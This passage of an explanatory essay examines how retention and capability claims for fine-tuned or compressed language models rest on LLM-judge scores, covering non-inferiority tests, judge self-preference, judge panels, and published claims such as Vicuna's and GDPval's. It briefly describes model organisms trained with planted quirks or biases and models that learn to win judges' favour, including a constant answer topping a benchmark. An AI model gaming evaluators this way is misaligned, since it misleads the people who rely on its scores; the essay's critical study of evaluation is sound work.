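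Comparing two organisms with the same rule mostly avoids this problem. There, changes in MT-Bench and the other measures didn't predict changes in the accuracy of the agent that saw only examples, which makes the result for the logit lens more credible. But among the organisms with a gender bias in medical decisions, a similar tool revealed less about the bias in those with higher MT-Bench ratios (a correlation of −0.40). A high ratio therefore doesn't guarantee that interpretability tools will work well on an organism, though a low one is a good reason to check it for damage.

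### Keeping knowledge but not instruction-following

In June 2026, Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* reported an informal study of three published collections of model organisms. The tests included MMLU, IFEval (which uses code to check whether a model followed instructions), and measures of how often a model refuses harmless requests and how consistent its preferences are. Most organisms did well on MMLU but considerably worse than their original models on IFEval. None came close to its original on every test.

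The researchers also found faults that a standard benchmark could easily miss. One organism misused its reasoning format in 44% of cases, while the original never did. Others repeated material from their training. In one group of organisms, 15.2% of 18,584 responses mentioned a fictional AI system or laboratory from the training documents. The researchers examined 300 of these and judged that 41% had nothing to do with the prompt, which would be about 6% of all the responses.

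Some readers objected in the comments on Arcadia Alignment's post. A developer of the organisms with the broken reasoning format explained that they had trained these models without reasoning and in a new chat format, which probably caused the fault. The developers' main results came from other models. Another commenter argued that a model trained to be poetic or flattering should be expected to score lower on IFEval, and that the organisms' quirks were merely more obvious than intended. The only drop that surprised this commenter was in an organism trained to be good.

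The second objection is fair for modified models whose intended behaviour conflicts with precise instructions. A model modified to write poetically that ignores a request for plain prose has changed in the way its developers wanted. Researchers therefore need to specify which abilities a modification was supposed to preserve before they count a lower score as damage.

But models can also lose instruction-following when nobody is trying to give them a quirk. Thede and colleagues started from ordinary chat models, and instruction fine-tuning on legal data had very different effects on them:

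| Model family | Knowledge and skills | Instruction-following |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −4.3% | −13.5% |
| Gemma | −11.3% | −2.9% |

The Llama models lost mainly instruction-following ability, while the Gemma models lost mainly knowledge and skills, especially in mathematics and coding. A good score on instruction-following is therefore weak evidence that a model has kept its knowledge and skills, and vice versa.

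A model can also pass both kinds of test and still have lost other abilities. After training on legal data, a Qwen model with 80 billion parameters gained 0.4% on MMLU-Pro and 0.7% on IFEval, but its performance in other languages fell by 16.4%. Averages can hide such losses too. Thede and colleagues found that models with almost no average change often had substantial losses in particular areas.

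### Ten judges that agree

Thede and colleagues calculated 52 measures for each model, 14 of which used an LLM judge. They gave the judge narrow questions, such as whether a source supports a single claim, and didn't tell it which model had written the answer. To check whether the choice of judge mattered, they compared ten judges. The relative changes had an average standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points across judges.

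This is good evidence that a large loss doesn't depend on the choice of judge. A drop of 14% would still be substantial under nearly any of the ten judges. The choice could matter for small changes, though, because CapTrack classifies any drop of less than 1% as no forgetting, and a drop of 0.5% under one judge could easily be 1.5% under another.

The figure doesn't show how close the judges are to human ratings. If all ten had the same error rates as the judge in the earlier example, each would report 85% retention when the true value was 75%, and their standard deviation would be zero. Dividing by the original model's score doesn't remove this error, because all ten judges pass the same share of bad answers.

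LLM judges may well share such errors, as the study of human-rights cases suggested. If fine-tuning makes answers shorter and all ten judges score long ones higher, they could all report a loss that people wouldn't see. Replacing one judge with another can reveal errors specific to one judge, but finding the errors they share requires human labels for answers from both the original and modified models.

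### A better score on a new skill

Sometimes a judge's score rises after a modification because the judge is grading the skill the training was meant to add. Shemla and colleagues wanted a small model to plan the use of industrial tools without reading a long description of them each time. They fine-tuned Gemma 4 E4B on about 1,700 examples by training adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters, and kept the model's own parameters fixed. A judge then graded the model's plans for 30 new scenarios on six criteria, including correctness, choice of tools and efficiency.

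To check what the model had kept, Shemla and colleagues used 100 multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, science and common sense:

| Model | Judge's grade for plans (1–5) | Multiple-choice accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with tool descriptions | 2.88 | 84% |
| Smaller adapter | 3.77 | 69% |
| Larger adapter | 3.88 | 67% |

The model became better at planning but lost general knowledge. Someone who saw only the judge's grades would conclude that it had improved, because the grades don't measure that loss.

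The paper has weak evidence for describing the difference between the two adapters as a trade-off between planning and retention. Another training run with the larger adapter and the same settings got a grade of only 3.60, so a difference of 0.11 could easily be chance. The adapters' accuracy differs by just two questions.

The loss compared with the original is much clearer. With the larger adapter, the model got 21 questions wrong that the original had answered correctly, and 4 right that the original had got wrong. If gains and losses were equally likely on those 25 questions, a split this uneven would happen less than once in 1,000 tests. The size of the loss is less certain because the original scored 84% at its usual numerical precision but 87% at the lower 8-bit precision. The retention ratio is 80% relative to the first score and 77% relative to the second.

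The planning grade is a poor measure of retention. The fine-tuned Qwen3 model scored 3.78, about the same as Gemma, even though its multiple-choice accuracy had fallen by 29 points. To measure retention, researchers need a test of something the original model could already do.

### Why "no significant drop" doesn't show retention

Papers often report that a modified model shows no significant drop. The data are then compatible with no loss, but they may also be compatible with a large one.

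Wang and colleagues used MT-Bench to score 19 organisms based on OLMo-2-1B. The original model scored 5.34. One organism, which its developers had trained to keep bringing up Italian food, scored 4.84, with a 95% interval from 4.31 to 5.37. The interval includes the original's score, so the drop isn't significant by this test. But the lower end of the interval is 1.03 points below the original's score, so the result is also compatible with a 19% loss.

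Twelve of the 19 intervals include the original model's score. Ten of those twelve also include a 10% loss, so in those cases MT-Bench can't distinguish no loss from a 10% loss. The intervals also don't account for uncertainty in the original model's score, which comes from the same small set of questions.

### Non-inferiority tests

A non-inferiority test starts from the assumption that the modified model has lost too much, and rejects that assumption only if the data are strong enough. Medical researchers use such tests to show that a cheaper or safer treatment isn't meaningfully worse than the standard one.

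Researchers first choose a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss they would still consider unimportant. They then score the original and modified models on the same prompts and calculate a 95% interval for the average loss. If the whole interval is below the margin, they can conclude that the loss is smaller than the margin. They must fix the margin before seeing the results; otherwise they could choose one just large enough for the model to pass.

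With a margin of 0.25 points, there are several possible results:

| Estimated loss | 95% interval | Significant drop? | Non-inferior? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.10 to 0.20 | No | Yes |
| 0.20 | −0.35 to 0.75 | No | No |
| 0.15 | 0.08 to 0.22 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.60 | 0.40 to 0.80 | Yes | No |

Reporting only "no significant drop" would make the first two results look the same, although the second is compatible with a loss three times the margin. In the third case, the model has almost certainly lost something, but less than the researchers decided would matter.

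The number of prompts required is approximately:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *s*² / (margin − true loss)²

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the difference between the two models' scores on a single prompt. The value 1.96 corresponds to the 95% interval, and 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of success if the assumed true loss is correct.

The OLMo organisms' intervals imply that the standard deviation of a model's scores across MT-Bench questions is about 2.5. If the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5 across questions, the differences between them have the same standard deviation. If the margin is 0.25 points (about 5% of the original model's score) and the modified model has lost nothing, the test needs (2.8 × 2.5/0.25)², or about 785 questions, almost ten times as many as MT-Bench has. If the modified model has lost 0.1 points, the test needs about 2,200.

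With only 80 questions, the smallest margin that gives an 80% chance of success is 0.78 points, or about 15% of the original model's score. MT-Bench can therefore support the claim that a model like this has lost less than 15% of its score, but usually not that it has lost less than 5%.

Measuring win rates takes a similar number of prompts. If the judge must pick a winner each time and the two models are equally good, showing that the modified model's true win rate is above 45% takes about 785 prompts. Researchers would have to decide whether 45% is an acceptable limit, which is hard because a win rate doesn't show how bad the losing answers are.

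The margin should be based on the loss in real quality that would matter, not just on the loss in the judge's score. With the judge from the earlier example, a 5-point fall in the judged pass rate corresponds to a true fall of 8.3 points. Ruling out a true loss of 5 points therefore requires a margin of 3 points on the judge's scale, which takes about 2.8 times as many prompts as a margin of 5. If the judge's errors differ between the two models, adding prompts will not correct for this.

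A poor judge can make a non-inferiority test easier to pass. If a judge gave every answer a 7, every modified model would pass, however small the margin. Researchers could detect this by checking whether the judge gives deliberately spoiled answers lower scores, as long as they spoil the answers by more than the margin.

Testing several abilities separately requires more prompts for each one. If a model has lost nothing and has an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent non-inferiority tests, it will pass all ten only 11% of the time. Raising the chance of passing all ten to 80% would require about a 98% chance of passing each test, which takes roughly twice as many prompts per ability.

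## Why a score can exceed the reference model's

Fine-tuned and compressed models sometimes score higher than their originals, which gives a retention ratio above 100%. This is possible because the original's score is one model's result on one test, not the maximum score. If the original averages 8.93 on MT-Bench, a model that averages a perfect 10 would have a ratio of 112%. If the original averages 5.34, as the small OLMo model did in Wang and colleagues' study, the ratio could reach 187%.

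The modified model may score higher than the original because it is better. The higher score may also come from chance, from its developers choosing the best of several versions, from the judge's preferences, or from mistakes the judge fails to detect. Repeating the test reveals only some of these causes.

### Extra training

Many modified models have had training that their originals did not. *Puzzle* (Bercovich, Ronen and colleagues, 2024) describes how Nvidia compresses language models by replacing or removing parts of their layers and then training the smaller model to imitate the original. The researchers reduced Llama 3.3 from 70 billion to 49 billion parameters this way, then briefly trained the compressed model for chat using instructions and human feedback.

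| Model | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.84 | 71.7 | 81.66 |
| Compressed, before chat training | 8.77 | 65.8 | 81.03 |
| Compressed, after chat training | 9.21 | 82.1 | 80.98 |

Compression lowered all three scores. The chat training then raised the two judged scores to 104% and 115% of the original model's and left MMLU almost unchanged.

The first and last rows alone don't show that compression improved the model, because the compressed model also received chat training that the original did not. To isolate the effect of compression, researchers could give the original the same training and compare the two models. If the original then scored more than the compressed model's 82.1 on Arena-Hard, compression would have reduced performance despite the 115% ratio.

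A newer Nvidia model had no such advantage. In *Nemotron-Labs-3-Puzzle-75B-A9B*, Bercovich, Abramovich and colleagues (2026) compressed a model from 121 billion parameters to 75 billion and focused the last stage of training on software engineering instead of chat. The compressed model scored 68.6 on the second version of Arena-Hard, compared with 72.8 for the original. This 4.2-point gap was the largest among the paper's 23 tests.

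### Chance

A score slightly above the reference model's may be due to chance alone. In *Puzzle*, a 51-billion-parameter model compressed from Llama 3.1 scored 8.99 on MT-Bench, and the original scored 8.93. *Puzzle* reports this as 100.67% of the original's accuracy. The difference adds up to about ten points over the benchmark's 160 grades.

The published averages don't show how much the two models' scores differ from question to question. Assuming those differences have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the 95% margin over 80 questions is 1.96 × 1.5/√80, or 0.33 points. With a measured lead of 0.06 points, the true difference could be anywhere from −0.27 to +0.39, and the retention ratio anywhere from 97% to 104%. The lead would be statistically significant only if the standard deviation were about 0.27 or less, which would require the two models to have almost identical scores on nearly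 every question.

Other scores in the paper suggest that a difference of 0.06 is well within the noise. What appears to be the same compressed model, before its final training, scored 8.67 on MT-Bench in two tables and 8.61 in another, with an MMLU score of 78.39 in all three. Another model the researchers built under similar constraints, also without the final training, scored 8.98 on MT-Bench and 78.54 on MMLU.

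Bercovich and colleagues also had three Nvidia annotators compare the 51-billion-parameter model's answers with the original model's on each of 169 prompts. The annotators didn't know which model had written which answer, and they found the two models comparable. With no ties, a win rate based on 169 prompts would have a margin of error of about 7.5 percentage points either way. The comparison is good evidence against a large loss in quality on such prompts, but it can't show that the compressed model is better.

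Neither test revealed the compressed model's worst weakness, which was handling long texts. MT-Bench couldn't have, because its conversations are short. On a subset of RULER, a test of long documents, the compressed model scored 11.6 at a length of about 65,000 tokens, compared with the original's 78.1, a retention ratio of 15%. The researchers had trained the compressed model only on texts of up to about 8,000 tokens.

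The simplest way to check for chance is to repeat the measurement. Nvidia's 2026 paper effectively did this by testing both the original and the compressed model at two levels of numerical precision. At 16 bits, the compressed model beat the original on two of the 23 tests, by 0.4 and 0.1 points. At 4 bits, it lost on both of those tests but won on another by 0.6 points. None of the three wins appeared at both levels, so chance is the most likely explanation for all three.

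### Changes on individual problems

An average can also hide gains and losses that cancel out. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) looked for this after training models to predict whether they could solve a problem or should pass it to a stronger model. Across eight settings in mathematics and coding, the models kept an average of 101.0% of their problem-solving ability. The researchers checked answers for correctness rather than using an LLM judge, so a judge's preferences can't explain the extra 1%.

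Each model attempted every problem several times, and problems were labeled solvable or not for that model based on the results. After training, 4.5% of the labels had changed. Measuring an unchanged model twice would change about 5.4% of them, so there was no sign that training had altered which problems the models could solve.

Many labels would change for an unchanged model because each label depends on only a few attempts. In the paper's main mathematics test, a problem counts as solvable if at least one of five attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem on 20% of attempts, that problem will be labeled "solvable" 67% of the time, so two measurements of the same model will give it different labels 44% of the time. A problem that the model solves on 90% of attempts will almost always get the same label.

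The training may still have produced a small real improvement. The paper's main results cover six models in mathematics and science, and ten of the 12 retention ratios for this training method were above 100%. If the training had no effect, a split at least this uneven would happen about 4% of the time. The 12 results aren't fully independent because the models answered the same questions, but several small gains are still better evidence than one.

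Researchers who use an LLM judge can make the same comparison. They generate a second set of answers from the original model, have the judge grade it, and count how many grades differ from the first set's. If the number of grades that differ between the modified model and the original is no higher than this count, the judge has found no change beyond ordinary variation.

### Choosing the best version

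Developers often save many versions of a model during training, test them all and publish the best. If they choose the best version using the same test they report, the published score will be too high on average, because the highest score usually reflects luck as well as ability.

Suppose ten versions are exactly as good as the original and all 11 scores vary independently by chance. The original has a 1 in 11 chance of getting the highest score, so at least one version will beat it 91% of the time. If each score has a standard error of 0.12 points, the best of the ten will score about 0.18 points above its true level on average. With an original that scores 8.93, that would look like a retention ratio of 102%. Even if every version had lost 0.1 points, the best one would still score above the original's true level on average.

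The chosen version has an advantage because it was picked from several for its high score, while the reference model gets only one attempt. Scoring the chosen version again on new prompts removes this advantage, since its luck on the old prompts won't carry over. Scoring it again on the old prompts removes only part of the advantage, because some versions happen to suit those prompts.

Selection may have slightly raised the scores of Nvidia's 51-billion-parameter model. Bercovich and colleagues tried seven combinations of training objectives, scored each resulting model on MMLU and MT-Bench, and used the highest-scoring combination for the final training run. They then reported the final model's scores on the same two tests. The effect is probably small, because that combination did best on both tests and the final run was nine times as long as the trials.

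In another experiment, the researchers split MMLU's 57 subjects in half and used one half to choose which parts of an 8-billion-parameter model to replace. On the other half, the resulting model scored 66.2%, compared with 64.9% for a model chosen by how closely its predictions matched the original's. The improvement therefore extended to subjects that hadn't influenced the choice. But the model chosen with MMLU scored 7.57 on MT-Bench, against 8.06 for the other, so selecting for one ability may have weakened another.

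### Judges that prefer their own answers

New prompts don't help when the judge favours the modified model. The best-studied example is self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own writing. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) examines whether this tendency is linked to a model's ability to recognise its own writing. Self-preference can raise a retention score when developers train a model on the judge's answers, because the model may begin to write like the judge and gain points that the original model couldn't.

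Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, measured self-preference in eight recent models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. Each model answered 620 clinical questions from practising American physicians. Each then ranked all eight answers to every question, in random order and without names. For every answer, the researchers calculated:

self-preference = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model that wrote it

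If a model ranks its own answer third and the other judges rank it fifth on average, its self-preference is 2 places. The average was 1.22 places, and all eight models favoured their own answers. The preference remained when the researchers removed the rubric, and it fell by about 0.09 places when they told the judges which model had written each answer. In conversations with simulated patients, it was between 0.53 and 0.62 places.

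Both ranks in the formula are for the same answer, so a model doesn't appear biased just because it writes well. But the formula doesn't show which rank is right. A model with unusual medical knowledge might write a better answer and be the only judge to recognise it. That could explain a few cases, but it is a poor explanation for all eight models, some of whose answers ranked among the weakest.

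LLM judges can overrate or underrate their own answers. *UDA* (2025) reports that self-preference on Arena-Hard ranged from −38% to +90% relative to other judges' scores. Researchers therefore have to measure self-preference for the judge they use, because subtracting a fixed amount won't correct for it.

### Whether self-preference reflects quality

A strong model should often prefer its own answers, because they are often better. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested how much of this preference is justified, using mathematics, factual questions and programming tasks with known solutions. Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven others, with each pair shown in both orders.

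The models that solved more problems also preferred their own answers more often. On mathematics problems where only one of the two answers was correct, Qwen2.5-72B, one of the strongest judges, was right 96.6% of the time when it chose its own answer. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose it 86% of the time.

These figures are compatible because a strong model's answer is seldom the wrong one. Suppose only one of the two answers is correct on each of 100 problems, and the judge wrote the correct one on 95. If it chooses its own answer on all 95 and on four of the other five, 96% of its choices in its own favour are right, even though it missed four of its five mistakes. A judge that always chose its own answer without reading either one would still be right 95% of the time.

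The 86% may reflect repeated mistakes rather than a judge's preference for its own writing. A model that solved a problem incorrectly may make the same mistake when it judges the answers, and it might accept that mistake from any model. Chen and colleagues found that judges made this error less often when they reasoned at length before giving a verdict, which fits this explanation.

Much of a strong judge's preference for its own answers is therefore justified, at least on problems with known solutions. This doesn't much help researchers who measure retention, because they need the judge to notice mistakes, which is where it does worst. The results also may not extend to ordinary chat. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) studied self-preference on open-ended tasks and tried to reduce it by changing the style of the answers and the data used to train the judge.

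### Style and confidence

Judges may favour their own answers because the style is familiar. Ansari and colleagues cite a study by Wataoka and colleagues, who found that LLM judges gave higher ratings than people did to text with low perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model. A judge's own writing tends to have low perplexity for that judge, but so does other conventional, fluent prose. Fine-tuning that makes a model's answers more conventional could therefore raise its score without making them more accurate.

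Style can even outweigh relevance. In another experiment that Ansari and colleagues describe, long medical answers received high scores even when researchers paired them with unrelated questions. Ansari and colleagues also warn that a medical answer can sound confidently correct and yet be incomplete, which is a reason to test whether a confident tone raises scores, though it doesn't show how large any effect is.

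Researchers can test whether style affects the score by rewriting the original model's answers in the modified model's style without changing the content. If the rewritten answers score as high as the modified model's, style probably explains the modified model's higher score. Someone should check the rewrites, because a model asked to make an answer sound more confident may also remove a necessary warning or correct a mistake.

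A judge can also be trained to ignore style. For FairJudge, Yang and colleagues changed the order, length, format and reasoning style of answers while keeping their meaning, then trained the judge to prefer verdicts that these changes didn't affect. Without this stage, its agreement with human labels fell from 76.8% to 75.7%. The small difference suggests that the training helped slightly, or that the human labels reflected some of the same style preferences, in which case ignoring those preferences wouldn't raise agreement.

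### Panels of judges

A panel gives each judge's preferences less weight. Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, averaged scores from three small models made by different companies, Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. On Arena-Hard, they compared the panel's ranking of models with the one from Chatbot Arena votes:

| Judge | Pearson correlation | Kendall's tau |
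|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.817 | 0.667 |
| Command R | 0.817 | 0.676 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.883 | 0.722 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.883 | 0.730 |
| Panel of three | 0.917 | 0.778 |

GPT-4 ranked another version of GPT-4 second, although humans ranked it fourth. The panel did better than any single judge and cost less than a seventh as much as GPT-4. But the paper lists only nine models, which form 36 pairs, so the difference in Kendall's tau means the panel put only about two more pairs in the right order than GPT-4 did.

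The panel also did well on questions with reference answers, where the judges only had to decide whether an answer contained the right information. On one dataset, its kappa with human labels was 0.763, compared with 0.627 for GPT-4. Telling GPT-4 not to overthink raised its kappa to 0.725, so much of the gap came from a poor prompt.

Verga and colleagues also found that the panel was less biased towards particular models. On a set of questions that required several searches, the differences between the panel's accuracy figures and the human ones had a standard deviation of 2.2, compared with 6.1 for GPT-3.5 alone. On a similar set, each model that also served as a judge scored itself more generously than the other judges did.

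Averaging across judges reduces self-preference but doesn't remove it. If one of three judges ranks an answer 1.22 places too high, the panel's average is about 0.4 places too high. With eight judges, the error falls to 0.15 places. When comparing a modified model with its original, researchers can avoid self-preference by excluding any judge that is related to either model or whose answers the developers used for training. But a panel can't correct a preference that all its members share, such as a liking for fluent prose.

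### Training towards the judge

A model can also learn what judges reward. In 2024, small models trained with SimPO, a form of preference training, passed GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2. GPT-4 Turbo is also the judge on that benchmark, so it preferred the small models' answers to its own, even though any self-preference would have lowered their scores.

A score above the reference model's may reflect a real improvement in how a model answers everyday requests. If people chose the preferred answers in its training data, a higher score may well mean that people would prefer the new answers. If a model similar to the judge chose them, the trained model learns the judge's preferences directly, including its mistakes. Either way, a win rate above 50% does not show that a small model has GPT-4 Turbo's knowledge or can solve the same problems.

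Researchers have even put a constant answer, unrelated to the prompts, at the top of a benchmark of this kind.

Other tests can show how far an improvement extends. Chat training raised the Arena-Hard score of Nvidia's 49-billion-parameter model by 16 points but didn't raise its MMLU score. This rules out a general gain in knowledge, but it doesn't show that the model only learned to produce answers the judge prefers, because chat training isn't supposed to teach academic subjects. The best test would be a blind comparison by people, on prompts that the developers hadn't used. The human comparison in the *Puzzle* paper tested a different model, which hadn't had this chat training.

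Scoring with a judge from another company is a cheaper test. If the gain disappears, the model has probably learned to produce answers that the first judge scores highly.

### Mistakes the judge misses

More fluent mistakes, which can hide part of a loss, can also hide all of it or even turn it into an apparent gain. The judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 passes 78% of the original model's answers when 80% are good. Suppose fine-tuning lowers the share of good answers to 60% and the judge's specificity to 0.4. The judge now passes:

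0.9 × 60% + 0.6 × 40% = 54% + 24% = 78%

The retention ratio is 100% even though there are a quarter fewer good answers. If specificity fell to 0.3, the pass rate would be 82% and the ratio 105%.

Smaller losses need a smaller change in the judge's errors:

| Good answers from the modified model | True loss | Specificity that keeps the pass rate at 78% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | None | 0.70 |
| 75% | 5 points | 0.58 |
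| 70% | 10 points | 0.50 |
| 60% | 20 points | 0.40 |

Specificity might fall like this if developers fine-tuned a model on the judge's answers. The model could then learn to make the judge's mistakes, which are especially hard for the judge to recognise, as Chen and colleagues found with Qwen2.5-72B. This could happen unintentionally, because developers commonly train small models on a stronger model's answers and also use strong models as judges.

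Repeating the test won't reveal this, but a panel of judges may if its members miss different mistakes. Fiedler recommends testing for it directly by measuring the judge's specificity separately for each model.

About 50 bad answers from each model would be enough to detect a fall from 0.7 to 0.4, since the difference would have a 95% margin of error of about 0.19. If 20% of the original model's answers and 40% of the modified model's are bad, finding 50 bad answers from each takes about 250 labels for the original and 125 for the modified model.

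The smaller shift from 0.7 to 0.58 is much harder to detect. Finding it with 80% probability requires about 250 bad answers from each model, which means labeling roughly 1,250 answers from the original and 1,000 from the modified model. With that many labels, researchers hardly need the judge, because about 1,100 human labels per model would give them the same chance of detecting the five-point loss directly.

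## How published capability claims have used judge scores

The first widely noticed claims based on LLM judges were that small open chatbots had caught up with ChatGPT. Recent claims are about work that takes professionals hours, including AI research, and the model being judged is sometimes stronger than the judge.

### Vicuna's 90%

In March 2023, a team of university researchers released Vicuna-13B, a chatbot they had trained for about $300. Their announcement, LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), claimed more than 90% of ChatGPT's quality. GPT-4 was the judge, and it also wrote the 80 test questions. For each question, it read Vicuna's answer alongside another chatbot's and graded both out of 10. The researchers then added up the grades:

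| Opponent | Opponent's total | Vicuna's total | Vicuna as a share of opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B | 513 | 694 | 135% |
| Alpaca-13B | 583 | 704 | 121% |
| Bard | 664 | 655.5 | 99% |
| ChatGPT | 693 | 638 | 92% |

The claim comes from the last row. But Vicuna's own total ranges from 638 to 704, although its answers were presumably the same each time. GPT-4 seems to have graded them more generously when the competing answer was weak. This 66-point range is wider than the 55-point gap between Vicuna and ChatGPT.

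The 92% ratio also makes Vicuna seem closer to ChatGPT than it was. LLaMA-13B, which had no training as an assistant, got 74% of Vicuna's total, so even very poor answers earned a high ratio. GPT-4 rated ChatGPT's answer above Vicuna's on 55% of the questions.

No human ratings supported the claim. LMSYS marked it with an asterisk, called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific", and warned that GPT-4 was not very good at judging code and mathematics. Many people repeated the figure without the asterisk.

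Later tests by some of the same researchers showed a larger gap. On MT-Bench, Vicuna-13B scored 6.39, which is 80% of the 7.94 scored by GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT. On MMLU, Vicuna-13B scored 52.1 and GPT-3.5 scored 70.0. Random guessing scores 25 on MMLU, so Vicuna-13B's margin over guessing was about 60% of GPT-3.5's.

### Guanaco and the imitation study

Two months after Vicuna, Tim Dettmers and colleagues announced Guanaco in *QLoRA*, a paper on fine-tuning with less memory. They reported that the largest version reached 99.3% of ChatGPT's performance after 24 hours of training on a single graphics processor. They used Vicuna's 80 questions and the same judge, GPT-4, but this time it assessed each pair of answers in both orders.

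Dettmers and colleagues also asked people to compare the chatbots. The human and GPT-4 rankings had a Spearman correlation of only 0.55, and their agreement on individual answers had a kappa of 0.25. The human comparisons therefore give only modest support to the 99.3% figure, which comes from GPT-4's scores.

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, published the same month by Arnav Gudibande, Eric Wallace and colleagues, tested what such scores miss. The researchers fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers, and crowdworkers rated about 70% of these imitation models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's own. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and academic subjects, the imitation models closed little or none of the gap to ChatGPT, except on tasks their training data covered well. Starting from a larger base model improved the results, but adding more imitation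 data had little effect.

The imitation models had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style but not its knowledge. Crowdworkers who didn't check the facts could easily miss the difference. An LLM judge that agreed perfectly with these crowdworkers would have made the same mistake, so validating it against them wouldn't have helped. The targeted tests revealed the missing knowledge because they had answer keys.

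The study applies more directly to Vicuna than to Guanaco, because Vicuna's developers trained it on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared, while most of Guanaco's training data came from volunteers. The study also doesn't show that either chatbot was useless, since both were much better at conversation than the base models they started from.

### GDPval's experts and its automated grader

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, avoids unqualified raters by hiring experts. It contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, written by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. A task might require a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a legal memo. For 220 of the tasks, experts from the task's occupation compared a model's work with a professional's without being told which was which.

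Experts rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the professional's 47.6% of the time. This headline result is based entirely on human judgment. The paper also describes models as matching or beating experts "in just over half the tasks", which doesn't fit the 47.6% unless it counts tasks differently. The comparisons weren't perfectly blind, because Grok sometimes identified itself by name and experts may have recognised other models by their style.

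Such grading is expensive. Each model attempted every task three times and three experts graded each attempt, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model, and a comparison took more than an hour on average. Patwardhan and colleagues therefore also built an automated grader based on GPT-5. They measured its agreement with the experts as:

agreement = average of (1 − |*H* − *A*|)

Here *H* is the expert's verdict and *A* is the grader's. Each is 1 if the model's work was preferred, 0 if the professional's was, and 0.5 for a tie. The grader's agreement with the experts was 65.7%, compared with 70.8% between experts.

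The five-point gap is less reassuring than it looks because the experts preferred the professional's work most of the time, which makes agreement easy. The paper lists win rates for four OpenAI models, from 12.5% for GPT-4o to 39.0% for GPT-5. Ignoring ties, a rule that always picked the professional's work would agree with the experts about 71% of the time on these four models. That is more often than the automated grader and as often as a second expert, yet the rule would give every model a win rate of zero.

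Chance agreement would be about 61%, so the automated grader's agreement beyond chance is only about half that of a second expert. This estimate is rough because the published agreement figures include ties and three other companies' models.

The grader also agreed less with the experts about capable OpenAI models, which Patwardhan and colleagues connect with self-preference. It is therefore least suitable for comparing a new OpenAI model with an older one, which might be the comparison its developers want most. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human experts and call the grader experimental.

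Even expert verdicts need careful interpretation. When a second group of experts reviewed tasks that GPT-5 had lost, they preferred GPT-5's work in about 23% of their ratings. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, and a prompt telling it to check its formatting raised its win rate with the experts by 5 percentage points. The gain is legitimate because a professional's client would care about formatting, but it doesn't mean GPT-5 had learned more law or accounting.

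The same experiments used an LLM judge in a safer role. A GPT-5 judge picked the best of four attempts at each task, and human experts did the final grading. Bad picks would lower GPT-5's score, but the judge didn't set the score itself.

### HealthBench and PaperBench

In two other OpenAI benchmarks from 2025, people write the rubric and an LLM judge applies it. HealthBench has 5,000 health conversations, and 262 physicians wrote criteria for the responses, such as whether a response recommends emergency care. GPT-4.1 decides whether a response meets each criterion. PaperBench asks an AI agent to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. The researchers developed its 8,316 rubric items with the papers' authors, and OpenAI's o3-mini checks the agent's work against these items.

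LLM judges produce the headline scores on HealthBench and PaperBench. OpenAI reported that its o3 model scored 60% on HealthBench and that the best agent on PaperBench, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21%.

Both benchmarks include a comparison of the judge with human graders. HealthBench compared GPT-4.1 with physicians on 34 criteria that apply to many conversations. GPT-4.1 reached a macro F1 of 0.71, comparable to how well individual physicians matched their colleagues. F1 combines the share of the judge's "met" verdicts that are right with the share of met criteria that the judge finds. Macro F1 averages this with the same calculation for "not met", so a judge that marks every criterion as met scores badly. On PaperBench's validation set, a small collection of hand-graded attempts, o3-mini scored 0.83.

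These figures show that the judges can apply a rubric reasonably well, but F1 alone doesn't show whether the reported score is too high or too low. Suppose an agent meets 20 of 100 rubric items. A judge that finds all 20 but wrongly passes 13 others has a macro F1 of 0.83 and reports a score of 33%. A judge that finds only 11 and wrongly passes none has the same macro F1 but reports 11%. Sensitivity and specificity would distinguish the two judges.

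The physicians' check also covered only the general criteria. Most of HealthBench's 48,562 criteria are specific to one conversation, and GPT-4.1 may be better or worse at grading those. A HealthBench score of 60% means the judge awarded 60% of the points the physicians had defined, not that the model gave good medical advice 60% of the time.

### How much of its research Claude leads

In September 2026, Anthropic used model ratings to report that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that the figure comes from an index that uses a scale developed by the research group Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, the level called "leads", it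 completes most of a task from a general prompt while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and Claude had not reached AL5 in any area that Anthropic measured.

Anthropic's own models assigned these levels. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. Neither Raj nor Business Today reports a comparison with human ratings of the same tasks.

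The line between AL3 and AL4 matters most, because around two-thirds of the work is at AL3. If the models wrongly moved a tenth of the AL3 work up to AL4, that would add about 7 points to the headline figure.

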